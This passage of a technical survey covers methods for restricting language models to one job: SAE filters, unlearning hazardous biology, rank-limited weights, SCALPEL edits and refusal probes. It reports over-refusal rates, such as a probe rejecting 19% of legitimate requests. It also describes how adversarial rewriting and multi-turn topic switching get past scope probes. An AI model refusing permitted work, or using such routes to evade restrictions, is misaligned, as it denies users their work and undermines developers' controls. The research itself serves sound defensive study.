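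A wide dictionary can separate concepts that PCA can't. Suppose a model uses activations of two numbers to represent three concepts, with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $v_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If each text contains one concept, and all three are equally common and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA can't rank one direction above another. Deleting any direction also damages at least two of the concepts.

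An SAE with three entries can use the three directions as both the rows of $A$ and the columns of $D$. For the activation $v_1$, the encoder computes $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, and $s$ turns these into $z = (1, 0, 0)$. Switching off the first entry removes the first concept and does not change the activations for texts about the other two.

The separation works well only when few concepts occur together. If a text contains the first two concepts, $h = v_1 + v_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ and the encoder gives $z = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The SAE reconstructs only half of the activation.

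### Permitting entries or blocking them

A retaining filter built from an SAE permits a set $P$ of entries that fire on in-scope text and switches off the rest:

$$h' = d + \sum_{i \in P} z_i D_i.$$

A removing filter subtracts the contributions of a set $B$ of entries tied to out-of-scope text:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in B} z_i D_i.$$

Both filters reduce the number of entries the model may use, but the activation keeps its width and may still vary in every dimension. In the example with three concepts, the directions of the first two entries span the whole plane, so an ordinary projection onto them would remove nothing. An SAE filter that permits only those two entries still blocks the third concept, because $v_3 = -v_1 - v_2$ and entries can't have negative values. The restriction comes from the encoder, which decides which entries fire. The encoder isn't linear, so a developer can't merge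 this filter into a weight matrix as they could with a projection, and the software has to run the SAE on every token.

The simplest way to choose $P$ is by firing frequency. The software company from the earlier examples could run its 500,000 tokens of past questions and answers through the SAE and permit every entry that fires on at least 0.01% of them, or 50 tokens. An entry for a rare error message that fires on only 20 tokens would then be filtered out when a customer asks about that error. A lower threshold would keep the entry but also admit entries that fired because one customer mentioned a holiday in Rome.

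Frequency alone works less well for choosing $B$, because the most common entries in medical text include those for punctuation and ordinary grammar. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) therefore first discards every entry that fires too often on ordinary text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, then ranks the rest by how often they fire on the unwanted text. A 1% threshold would discard an entry that fires on 20% of medical tokens and 2% of ordinary ones, whereas a rule based on the ratio of the two frequencies would keep it.

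### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so the developer has to decide whether to keep the error $h - \hat h$. The formula for the retaining filter drops it, while the one for the removing filter keeps it. A retaining filter could also add the error back, which would make it equivalent to a removing filter that blocks every entry outside $P$.

Suppose the first concept in the text with two concepts is out of scope. If we switch off its entry and keep the error, we get $(0, 0.87)$, which equals $0.5v_1 + v_2$, so half of the unwanted concept remains. If we also drop the error, we get $0.5v_2$, which removes the unwanted concept but halves the wanted one.

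Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back is a bigger problem for a retaining filter, which is meant to block everything the developer hasn't listed. The error contains whatever the SAE didn't learn to represent, so all of that passes through the filter.

Larger dictionaries may not solve this. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) found that SAEs of different sizes largely fail on the same tokens, and that a linear function can predict a significant part of the error. He hypothesizes that some parts of the activation space contain features that are almost always active, which a method built on sparsity handles badly.

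Engels also froze an SAE inside a model and fine-tuned the layers around it to match the original model's predictions. This removed 30 to 55% of the extra prediction error caused by inserting the SAE. A developer could try the same fine-tuning only on in-scope text, which might recover the model's performance on its job without restoring other abilities.

Training the SAE on the job's subject can also shrink the in-scope error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more of the variance on such text than general SAEs did. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) instead keeps a general SAE and trains a second one on its error in a particular domain. An SAE trained only on in-scope text suits a retaining filter that drops the error, because it should reconstruct that text well and have few entries for anything else.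 But it might still reconstruct out-of-scope text from entries for general language, so the developer would have to measure how much out-of-scope ability survives.

### Hernandez's filters

Hernandez compared his least-privilege SAE filters with two ordinary ways of restricting a model: prompting and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices added to the original weights. He concluded that the filters increased safety relative to both but left room for improvement.

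Prompting and standard fine-tuning may be weak baselines. Delcourt and colleagues found that prompting was fragile and largely failed to keep two small Llama models to science questions, and it often made them worse at answering those questions. Standard fine-tuning worked better, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly. A filter could therefore beat both methods and still leave a model with much of its ability in other subjects.

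Delcourt and colleagues also doubted that training an SAE for each restricted model would be affordable, and suggested designing an algorithm to control existing SAEs instead. Most work on removing filters has done this.

### Blocking copyrighted text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including copyrighted ones. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, tried to stop this by switching off SAE entries in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded each entry's strongest activation in every text and scored the entry by

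$$Q(i) = \Pr\left[z_i^{\text{copyrighted}} > z_i^{\text{general}}\right],$$

the probability that it fires more strongly on a random copyrighted text than on a random general one. This is the AUROC of a classifier that uses only entry $i$. The method blocks the 1,000 entries with the highest scores. Whenever one of them exceeds a threshold, the filter sets it to zero, decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error back.

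Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each model's continuations matched the protected source text. A method's *win rate* is the probability that it reduces similarity more than a randomly chosen method does, on a random example and measure. The table gives the average win rates for news articles (NewsQA) and books (BookSum).

| Test | Model | No protection | Best other method | SCOPE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
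| News | Gemma 2 9B | 12.9% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| News | Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| Books | Gemma 2 9B | 6.8% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Books | Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Filtering reduced accuracy on MMLU only slightly, from 67.3% to 66.7% in Gemma and from 63.5% to 63.1% in Llama. Blocking 2,000 entries raised Llama's win rate on books to 72.5% but began to harm general performance. Doubling the selected entries' activations made Llama reproduce more protected text, which is evidence that the entries help cause the copying.

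A win rate only ranks methods against one another, so it doesn't show how much protected text the filtered models still output. These models also kept their knowledge of the protected articles. Gemma's score on questions about them fell only from 60.9 to 59.4, and Llama's from 59.3 to 59.2. This suits copyright, where the aim is to stop a model from reciting an article while leaving it able to discuss the facts, but a developer who wants to remove a capability needs to remove the facts too.

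Many of the blocked entries responded to features such as character dialogue and plot transitions, which also occur in unprotected stories. Zhang and colleagues take the entries' semantic content as evidence that the filter targets the substance of protected works. It could equally mean that the filter partly suppresses storytelling. Testing the models' original fiction would help settle this.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

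Farrell and colleagues tested SAE entries on a body of knowledge, using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous expertise. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

One entry in the older Gemma 2B fired on text about mutations, fitness and natural selection. With this entry set to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 99%. *Clamping* the entry to about $-20$ whenever it fired made the model equally confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy on unrelated subjects didn't fall until the clamp went below $-30$.

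Clamping an entry to $-c$ gives

$$h' = h - (z_i + c)D_i.$$

The term $z_iD_i$ removes what the entry contributed, and $cD_i$ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The entry's strongest activation was 10.88, so with $c = 20$ most of the change came from the push. This makes the method closer to activation steering than to a filter that only deletes, and raises the question of whether the direction of the push matters.

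Farrell and colleagues tested this by pushing the activations along random, unrelated entries whenever the chosen entries were active. In Gemma 2 2B, this made the unlearning much weaker, so the biology directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well, so it seems that the chosen entries detected biology and the push disrupted whatever the model did next.

Clamping between 10 and 20 entries made Gemma 2 2B fail a significant share of the hazardous questions. But it reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), a fine-tuning method that pushes activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to improve.

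Zeroing entries failed in that experiment but worked in SCOPE. This may be because SCOPE zeroes up to 1,000 entries, while Farrell and colleagues zeroed one. Another possible explanation is that disrupting word-for-word recall is easier than making a model forget a fact. Patil, Zhou and colleagues also zero entries in *LLM Neurosurgeon*, and they report removing chosen topics while preserving general performance.

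### Intervening only on suspicious requests

A clamp that acts whenever an entry fires will also act on a harmless sentence that happens to mention mutations. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, avoid this by judging the whole input first. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works as follows:

1. Average each entry's squared activation on hazardous text and on ordinary text. Among the entries with the highest ratios between the two, select those with the highest hazardous scores, typically 10 to 20.
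2. For a new input, compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected entry fires.
3. Compare that share with a threshold, usually its 95th percentile on ordinary text.
4. If the share is higher, clamp every selected entry to $-c$ on every token. Otherwise, leave the activations unchanged.

Squaring gives more weight to strong activations. An entry that fires on 3 tokens with strength 10 contributes 300 to the sum, while one that fires on 100 tokens with strength 1 contributes 100. Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring by showing that the effect of removing an entry grows with the square of its activation if the entry shifts the model's output in proportion to its activation and some further simplifying assumptions hold.

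They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, again using only questions that the unmodified model always answered correctly. The guardrail cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. Random guessing would give 25%. The filtered model still answered 99.3% of the unrelated questions correctly. These results use the settings that lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions most while preserving at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated ones.

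The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which are fairly easy to tell apart from virology. In a harder test, the method had to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books but keep knowledge of a fan encyclopedia about them. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. Word-for-word recall of the books fell less, from 15.8 to 8.7.

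Most of the precision comes from the threshold. When the researchers applied strong clamps to every input, the model lost the hazardous knowledge but also some general accuracy. The clamp is crude because it changes every token of a flagged input by almost the same large amount, at least in the Harry Potter test, where $c$ was 500, unless the entries' own activations are comparable to $c$. The method therefore works mainly by detecting the subject and then disrupting the model, and the detection could be done without an SAE.

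If the software company set the threshold at the 95th percentile for its own customers' questions, about one in-scope request in twenty would trigger the clamp. A higher threshold would clamp fewer of these requests but miss more out-of-scope ones. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) likewise reports that conditional clamping reduced harmful answers in Gemma 2 2B and retained performance on harmless questions.

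The SAE did have one advantage over an ordinary trained detector, which is that its entries could be chosen without examples of text to remove or keep. Muhamed and colleagues also selected 20 entries by searching published descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". After they tuned the threshold by hand, this version still beat RMU and the earlier SAE method.

### Training the entries off

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE entries to guide a lasting change to the weights, rather than to build a removable filter. It selects entries that fire much more often, and with much higher total activation, on the unwanted text than on related harmless text. LoRA fine-tuning then lowers these entries' activations on the unwanted text, while two other terms in the training loss keep the model's activations close to the original on harmless text.

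The CRISP paper tests collateral loss more strictly than Muhamed and colleagues do, because the abilities the model must keep include school and college biology. This is close to Casper's biology-exam standard. The table compares CRISP with RMU. A language model rated the fluency of text about biology from 0 to 2.

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
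|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP reduced both models' accuracy on hazardous biology to near chance, while lowering their accuracy on ordinary biology by less than three percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that SAE entries can separate neighbouring areas of knowledge. Fluency fell more, especially in Llama. CRISP's advantage over other methods was smaller on cybersecurity, partly because the original models scored only 41% and 34%.

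Some of the selected entries fired on more than one subject. One in Gemma had a published description about flowers but also fired on text about viral replication. Another, described as being about financial crises, fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. A filter that switched these entries off everywhere might damage a model's knowledge of flowers or banking. CRISP reduces that risk by suppressing them only on the unwanted text.

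### The dispute over whether SAEs are useful

A developer could skip the SAE and look for useful directions in the activations directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the two approaches for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on others. If SAE entries match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads only a few of them should ignore accidental patterns and work well on new jailbreaks.

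But an ordinary linear probe on the activations did better than the SAE probes, and was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE entry couldn't fit its training data. A probe on about 20 entries could fit the training data and handle similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It too did worse on new prompts than a probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. A filter that adds the reconstruction error back would restore that information without passing it through the dictionary.

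Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Engels also got negative results when testing how well probes on SAE entries generalise and how much data they need. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which detects requests for private information, found directions derived from SAEs less accurate on average than plain probes, although the best reached 99.6%. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened entries tied to refusal, which made the model resist jailbreaks better but perform worse on general benchmarks, even with safe inputs.

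Smith and colleagues drew limited conclusions from their results. They found SAEs helpful for spotting accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and removing those differences may have helped the linear probes. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an SAE could work properly and still have no feature for it.

Smith and colleagues also counted Farrell and colleagues' unlearning results as evidence against SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues got the opposite result with an SAE from the same public collection, so the earlier method's weakness came at least partly from how it used the entries. But they didn't compare their method with a linear probe that triggers an ordinary steering vector, the simpler alternative that Smith and colleagues' results support.

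*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Across four models, shifting activations in the SAE's dictionary protected against jailbreaks better than adding the difference between average activations directly. The shift often required tens or hundreds of entries, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that one entry captures too little. A developer who reads through a short list of entries and switches off the dangerous ones will probably leave much of the ability intact.

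Google DeepMind has since released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring SAEs, lists more than 64 million entries from SAEs and related networks across ten Gemma 3 models. Developers who build on one of those models can avoid most of the training cost that worried Delcourt and colleagues, but they would still have to train their own SAE for a model without a public one.

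## Limiting the rank of the weights, request by request

Projections and SAE filters limit which directions an activation may contain. Rauba and colleagues instead restrict the weight matrices that compute the activations. Each matrix has a setting that limits how many independent directions it can use, and the software can change that setting for every request. They call the setting the model's *privilege*, after the principle of least privilege. At the highest setting, the model behaves much like the original.

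### How nested weights work

A weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation $x$ into an output $Wx$. A *Nested Least-Privilege Network* (NLPN) replaces $W$ with the product of two matrices, $W \approx BA$. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest rank allowed, $A$ has $r_{\max}$ rows and $B$ has $r_{\max}$ columns. Row $A_i$ measures how much of one pattern the input contains, and column $B_i$ is the direction that the matrix writes in response. At setting $g$, the software uses only the first $g$ rows and columns:

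$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_iA_i.$$

Suppose $A$ has the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and $B$ has the columns $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. For the input $(3, 1)$, the rows give 4 and 2. With $g = 2$, the output is $4 \times (1, 2) + 2 \times (3, 0) = (10, 8)$. With $g = 1$, it is $(4, 8)$. The input $(4, 0)$ gives $(16, 8)$ with $g = 2$, but with $g = 1$ it gives $(4, 8)$, the same output as the first input. Every output with $g = 1$ is a multiple of $(1, 2)$.

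The settings are nested, because any output that a matrix can produce from the first $g$ columns of $B$ can also be produced from the first $g + 1$. Lowering $g$ therefore acts like a retaining filter on the matrix's output, much as a projection can be built into the weights. But the residual stream carries existing information past a restricted perceptron unchanged, even when $g = 0$ and the perceptron adds nothing to the stream.

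Nested outputs don't guarantee that the model keeps every ability as $g$ rises. The weights are fixed in deployment, so each setting of $g$ produces one particular model. A question answered correctly at $g = 300$ could in principle be answered incorrectly at $g = 400$, because later layers respond to the change in complicated ways. Rauba and colleagues expect accuracy to rise with $g$ on average, and their experiments test this.

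They also argue that lowering the rank protects a model in a way that screening its answers can't. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. The formula still applies to the restricted model, because a language model of any rank normally gives every possible answer some probability. The restriction therefore helps only if it makes $p$ very small. They claim instead that repeated attempts can't recover an ability that the restricted model lacks, though elsewhere in the same paper they accept that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning might recover a suppressed ability.

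### Training the model to work at every rank

SVD provides the starting values for $A$ and $B$, with the strongest directions first. A developer could stop there and drop the weakest directions when a request calls for less privilege. Rauba and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and perplexity rose sharply and unevenly well before they reached low ranks. The original training had used only the full matrices, so the later layers had never been trained on the outputs of truncated ones. SVD's ranking by strength, like PCA's ranking by variance, can also differ from how much the answers depend on each direction.

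The remedy is further training at many ranks. Each step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of text at full rank and measure the prediction error, $L(r_{\max})$.
2. Choose a lower setting $g$ at random, run the same batch, and measure $L(g)$.
3. Adjust $A$ and $B$ to reduce a weighted total of the two errors.

The total is

$$e^{-s_{r_{\max}}}L(r_{\max}) + s_{r_{\max}} + e^{-s_g}L(g) + s_g,$$

where training also adjusts the number $s$ for each rank. For a given error $L$, the total is lowest when $s = \ln L$, which gives that error a weight of $1/L$. An error of 4 thus gets half the weight of an error of 2, so the larger errors at low rank don't dominate training. Including the full rank in every step protects the model's normal performance.

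After this training on MiniPile, a collection of general text, perplexity stayed close to its full-rank value at most rank settings and rose gradually at the lowest ones, so the setting is predictable enough to use. But like Sakr and Khailany's retraining, the training also teaches the model to do general work with fewer directions, which a developer trying to remove abilities would want to avoid.

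### Hard problems fail before easy ones

Rauba and colleagues first tested the method on three true-or-false tasks. The model had to decide whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string was longer than another, or whether a string contained a given sequence of letters. Each task had graded difficulty levels, with longer strings and deeper nesting at the higher ones. The table shows average accuracy at full rank and at one-sixteenth of full rank, the lowest rank in their comparison of decision rules.

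| Model | Brackets: full | Lowest | Length: full | Lowest | Substring: full | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 92% | 99% | 71% | 100% | 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% | 87% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 97% |

Random guessing would score about 50% if true and false answers were equally common, so even the worst of these results shows substantial remaining ability. Llama 3.2 1B lost almost nothing when the rank was cut by a factor of sixteen, so the cut could help someone who wants a cheaper model, but it barely restricted what this one can do.

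At moderate ranks, Pythia-1B could still solve easy bracket problems, but its accuracy on deeply nested ones fell sharply. A developer who wants a model to do only one job needs to restrict it by subject rather than by difficulty. If the software company lowered the rank everywhere, its assistant might fail at a difficult debugging question and still answer an easy question about medicine. Restricting by subject requires finding parts of the model that matter more for one subject than for another.

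### Suppressing chemistry and biology

Rauba and colleagues looked for such parts in the perceptrons of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each perceptron has three matrices. The up and gate projections expand the activation, and the down projection writes the result back to the residual stream. They replaced these matrices with nested versions, trained the model on about a billion tokens of MiniPile, and then lowered the rank of one matrix at a time. They measured the effect on five MMLU subjects: biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

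Most changes had no statistically significant effect. A few damaged some subjects more than others, most often when they affected the down projection. In Qwen, the strongest effects tended to occur in earlier layers, while in Llama 3.2 1B they were spread more widely. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each model.

The researchers then searched for combinations of cuts that would suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, and spare the other subjects. The search scored each combination by

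$$\bar a_{\text{keep}} - 2\bar a_{\text{suppress}} - 100\sum_t \max(0, \Delta_t - 0.01),$$

where $\bar a$ is average accuracy as a fraction and $\Delta_t$ is the accuracy lost on subject $t$, one of those to keep. A loss of one percentage point carries no extra penalty. A loss of three points costs $100 \times 0.02 = 2$, as much as the search could gain by reducing accuracy on the unwanted subjects from 100% to zero. The search therefore had a strong incentive to avoid collateral loss.

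The search found combinations that lowered performance in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on the other subjects. Rauba and colleagues call the results "overwhelming evidence" that selective restriction is feasible. They report no degradation elsewhere, although their appendix refers to limited collateral damage and their search allowed a one-point loss. Their claim seems too strong for the evidence.

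They don't discuss how close accuracy on the suppressed subjects came to chance, which is 25% on MMLU. Such a small model probably had little knowledge to lose, since even the larger Llama models that Delcourt and colleagues tested did poorly on science questions. A drop of several points might bring a weak model most of the way to chance, while a strong model would keep most of its chemistry knowledge after the same drop.

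The search could also evaluate up to about 2,000 combinations before it refined the best one. The researchers don't describe testing the chosen combination on questions that the search hadn't used. The best of so many combinations on a fixed set of questions tends to look more selective than it is, because some of its apparent selectivity is luck.

The search also works as a blacklist. It needs a list of subjects to suppress and another of subjects to preserve, and it doesn't control what happens to other subjects. Lowering the rank everywhere needs no lists, but in the bracket tasks it mainly separated hard problems from easy ones.

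### What a probe finds at low rank

Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a low rank prevents a model from computing an answer or only from giving it. They trained Pythia-1B on the bracket task and prompted it to refuse and write a poem about the moon. They then trained a new linear probe at each rank to read the correct answer from the final layer's activations.

At ranks of 512 and above, out of 2,048, the model's answers under this prompt were close to chance, but the probe was almost as accurate as the model had been with an ordinary prompt. The instruction had stopped the model from giving the answer, but the answer was still in its activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy fell to near chance too. The model did badly even with the ordinary prompt, so its failure to answer no longer depended on the instruction to refuse.

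This is evidence that a low enough rank can stop a computation, but it covers only one artificial task. A linear probe at the final layer would also miss information that an earlier layer held or that the model encoded non-linearly. The rank had to be very low, too. The probe failed at rank 64, but in the comparison of decision rules, Pythia-1B still solved 87% of the bracket problems at rank 128. A limit of 64 across the whole model would probably damage many other abilities.

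The researchers didn't run the probe test on the models with suppressed chemistry, so the test doesn't show whether those models had lost their knowledge of chemistry or had only become worse at choosing among the multiple-choice answers. They also acknowledge that a computation may be spread over several layers, so a cut in one layer might not remove it completely.

### Learning an edit that removes one ability

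Searching among existing directions works only if some of them happen to matter mainly for the unwanted ability. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, let training find the directions instead. They leave the original matrix $W_0$ unchanged and add a LoRA edit of rank $r$:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

They use $r = 2$ for most experiments, so each edit reads two patterns from the input and writes two directions. The edits apply to both attention and perceptron matrices. Here, a low rank limits the size of the change, while in an NLPN it limits what remains of the original matrix. The software could in principle attach an edit for only some requests.

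The training data pairs a correct answer $y^+$ with an incorrect one $y^-$. For "What do bees make?", the pair is "honey" and "milk". The main part of the loss is

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. If "honey" has probability 0.8 and "milk" 0.01, the difference is 4.4. When the two are equal, it is zero, and the model can no longer tell which is right. Another term penalises the size of the edit's output on general text, so training favours edits that react to the target task and stay quiet elsewhere. Two further terms keep the edit's weights small and mostly close to zero.

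In the main test on Llama 3.2 1B, Fu and colleagues removed five abilities one at a time by changing only the ten most important components for each. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on identifying who received an object in a sentence, 28 on moral reasoning, 21 on common sense, and 20 each on translation and analogies. Perplexity rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2. A score covering 24 kinds of task started at 0.50 and ended between 0.47 and 0.50.

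Eight other methods did worse, but they were weak baselines. Most of them only locate important components, so the researchers added noise to the components each one chose. Adding noise is a much cruder edit than one trained to preserve everything else.

The method also worked on six models of up to 9 billion parameters, though the drop in common-sense performance ranged from 10 points in Qwen3 4B to 38 in Ministral 8B. Collateral loss varied just as widely in a broader test of 24 abilities. The next table gives some of the results. Before each edit, perplexity was 11.12 and the overall score was 0.497.

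| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Overall score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.29 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 13.56 | 0.413 |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |
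| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 0.519 |

Removing mathematics or moral reasoning appears highly selective. Removing common sense lowered the overall score by almost a quarter, and removing language generation more than quadrupled perplexity. Fu and colleagues attribute the damage from removing abilities such as dialogue to broad circuitry that many tasks share, and a company's assistant depends on the same circuitry.

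The accuracies of 0% are less impressive than they look. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model with no knowledge should score about 50%. Unless the probabilities were exactly tied, a model that scores 0% gave the wrong option a higher probability every time. It can still tell the answers apart, and anyone who knew this could find the correct one by choosing the less probable option. The loss allows this because it keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal. A developer could prevent it by penalising the size of the gap between them rather than its signed value.

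The tests are also small and easy. Each task has 200 to 400 examples, and only a tenth of them are used for testing, so a 20-point drop is at most eight questions. In the translation examples, the model has to give the French for words like "cat" or "water". Making it get such words wrong is much less than removing its ability to translate.

Fu and colleagues compared ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that rank 2 was the most consistent. Higher ranks generally removed less, which the researchers interpret as support for their view that abilities occupy few dimensions. But the evidence is mixed. The rank-2 edit lowered accuracy on common sense by 21 points, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by only 3. A rank-4 edit can do anything a rank-2 edit can, so its weaker result must come from the training and isn't evidence of how many dimensions the ability has. A rank-2 edit also has two directions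 in each matrix it changes, so it has many more across a whole model. The researchers note that two dimensions may be enough to disable an ability without being the ones the model uses for it.

### Deciding when to restrict

Rauba and colleagues divide a system that restricts only some requests into three parts. A monitor produces a *signal* about the request, an allocator applies a *decision rule* to the signal, and an enforcer changes the model. At the software company, the monitor might score how medical a question seems, the allocator might compare the score with a threshold, and the enforcer might lower the rank of the weights. Muhamed and colleagues' SAE guardrail has the same three parts, but its enforcer uses a clamp.

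Rauba and colleagues tested decision rules that use the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of its most likely answer. One rule starts at the lowest rank and moves up a step whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Another jumps straight to full rank. They compared these rules with always using the lowest rank that reached a target accuracy on validation data. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B on the substring task, averaged over targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

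| Decision rule | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always full rank | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed rank | 92% | 597 |
| Increase step by step | 89% | 291 |
| Jump to full rank | 90% | 859 |

Increasing the rank step by step used an average rank about half that of the fixed setting, but accuracy was three points lower and the method needed some extra computation. These rules give harder requests a higher rank, regardless of whether the user should receive an answer. A hard question about virology would leave the restricted model uncertain, so the system would raise the rank. Restricting a model to one job requires a signal that indicates whether a request belongs to that job.

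Rauba and colleagues suggest that signals could also include facts about the user, such as their role, but their experiments used only the prompt. A role is harder to manipulate than a prompt because customers can't easily change the permissions on their accounts. However, if all customers have the same permissions, their roles don't help distinguish those who ask about medicine from the rest.

### Detecting out-of-scope requests

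The obvious signal is a probe's classification of each request. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* compared this with several ways of training or instructing a model to refuse. The probe leaves the language model unchanged. It averages the model's activations at each layer over every token except the first, scales the averages to the same length, and joins them into one vector. A small network with 256 hidden units then uses this vector to accept or reject the request.

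The alternatives included a system prompt, DPO, and fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals. Another was *Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 method that trains the model to keep its activations close to their original values on in-scope prompts and to make them perpendicular to their original values on out-of-scope prompts. This disrupts the model's answers to out-of-scope prompts, often reducing them to repeated text.

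The researchers defined two jobs for Mistral 7B. One combined six language tasks, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and the other combined school mathematics with working out what a described program would produce. When training for one job, they used the other job's tasks as out-of-scope examples. Every trained method refused at least 95% of out-of-scope requests of the kinds it had seen in training, but refusal rates varied much more for new kinds, such as biology questions and requests for recipes.

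| Method | Language job: in-scope refused | New out-of-scope refused | Mathematics job: in-scope refused | New out-of-scope refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

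The probe refused more than 90% of the new kinds of out-of-scope request for both jobs, but it also refused 19% of legitimate requests in the language job. Fine-tuning seldom refused legitimate requests, but it let through 72% of the new out-of-scope ones in the language job. It did better in other tests with more varied examples of what to refuse. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning and probes unless the examples lack this variety, partly because Circuit Breakers need careful tuning.

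Models could also be restricted to narrower tasks, such as summarising news but no other kind of text. The probe was the most stable method when the amount of training data varied, but it did poorly on the smallest Llama model. The researchers suggest that a small model packs its information into fewer dimensions, making that information harder for a small probe to separate.

None of the methods was close to perfect against adversarial prompts. In the sentiment test, the probe held up best against an attack that used another language model to rewrite prompts until one worked. It did worse when the conversation began with a legitimate request and then switched to a new kind of out-of-scope request. This may be because the probe averages over every token, so the legitimate request shifts the average towards the permitted task. The software company could limit this by running the probe on each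 new message separately, but the probe might then misclassify short replies that depend on earlier context.

Delcourt and colleagues tested a simpler probe on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, treating the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions in MMLU as in scope and the rest as out of scope. They trained a linear classifier, using logistic regression, on the activations from every fifth layer and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. When the classifier labeled a question as outside STEM, the system refused to answer.

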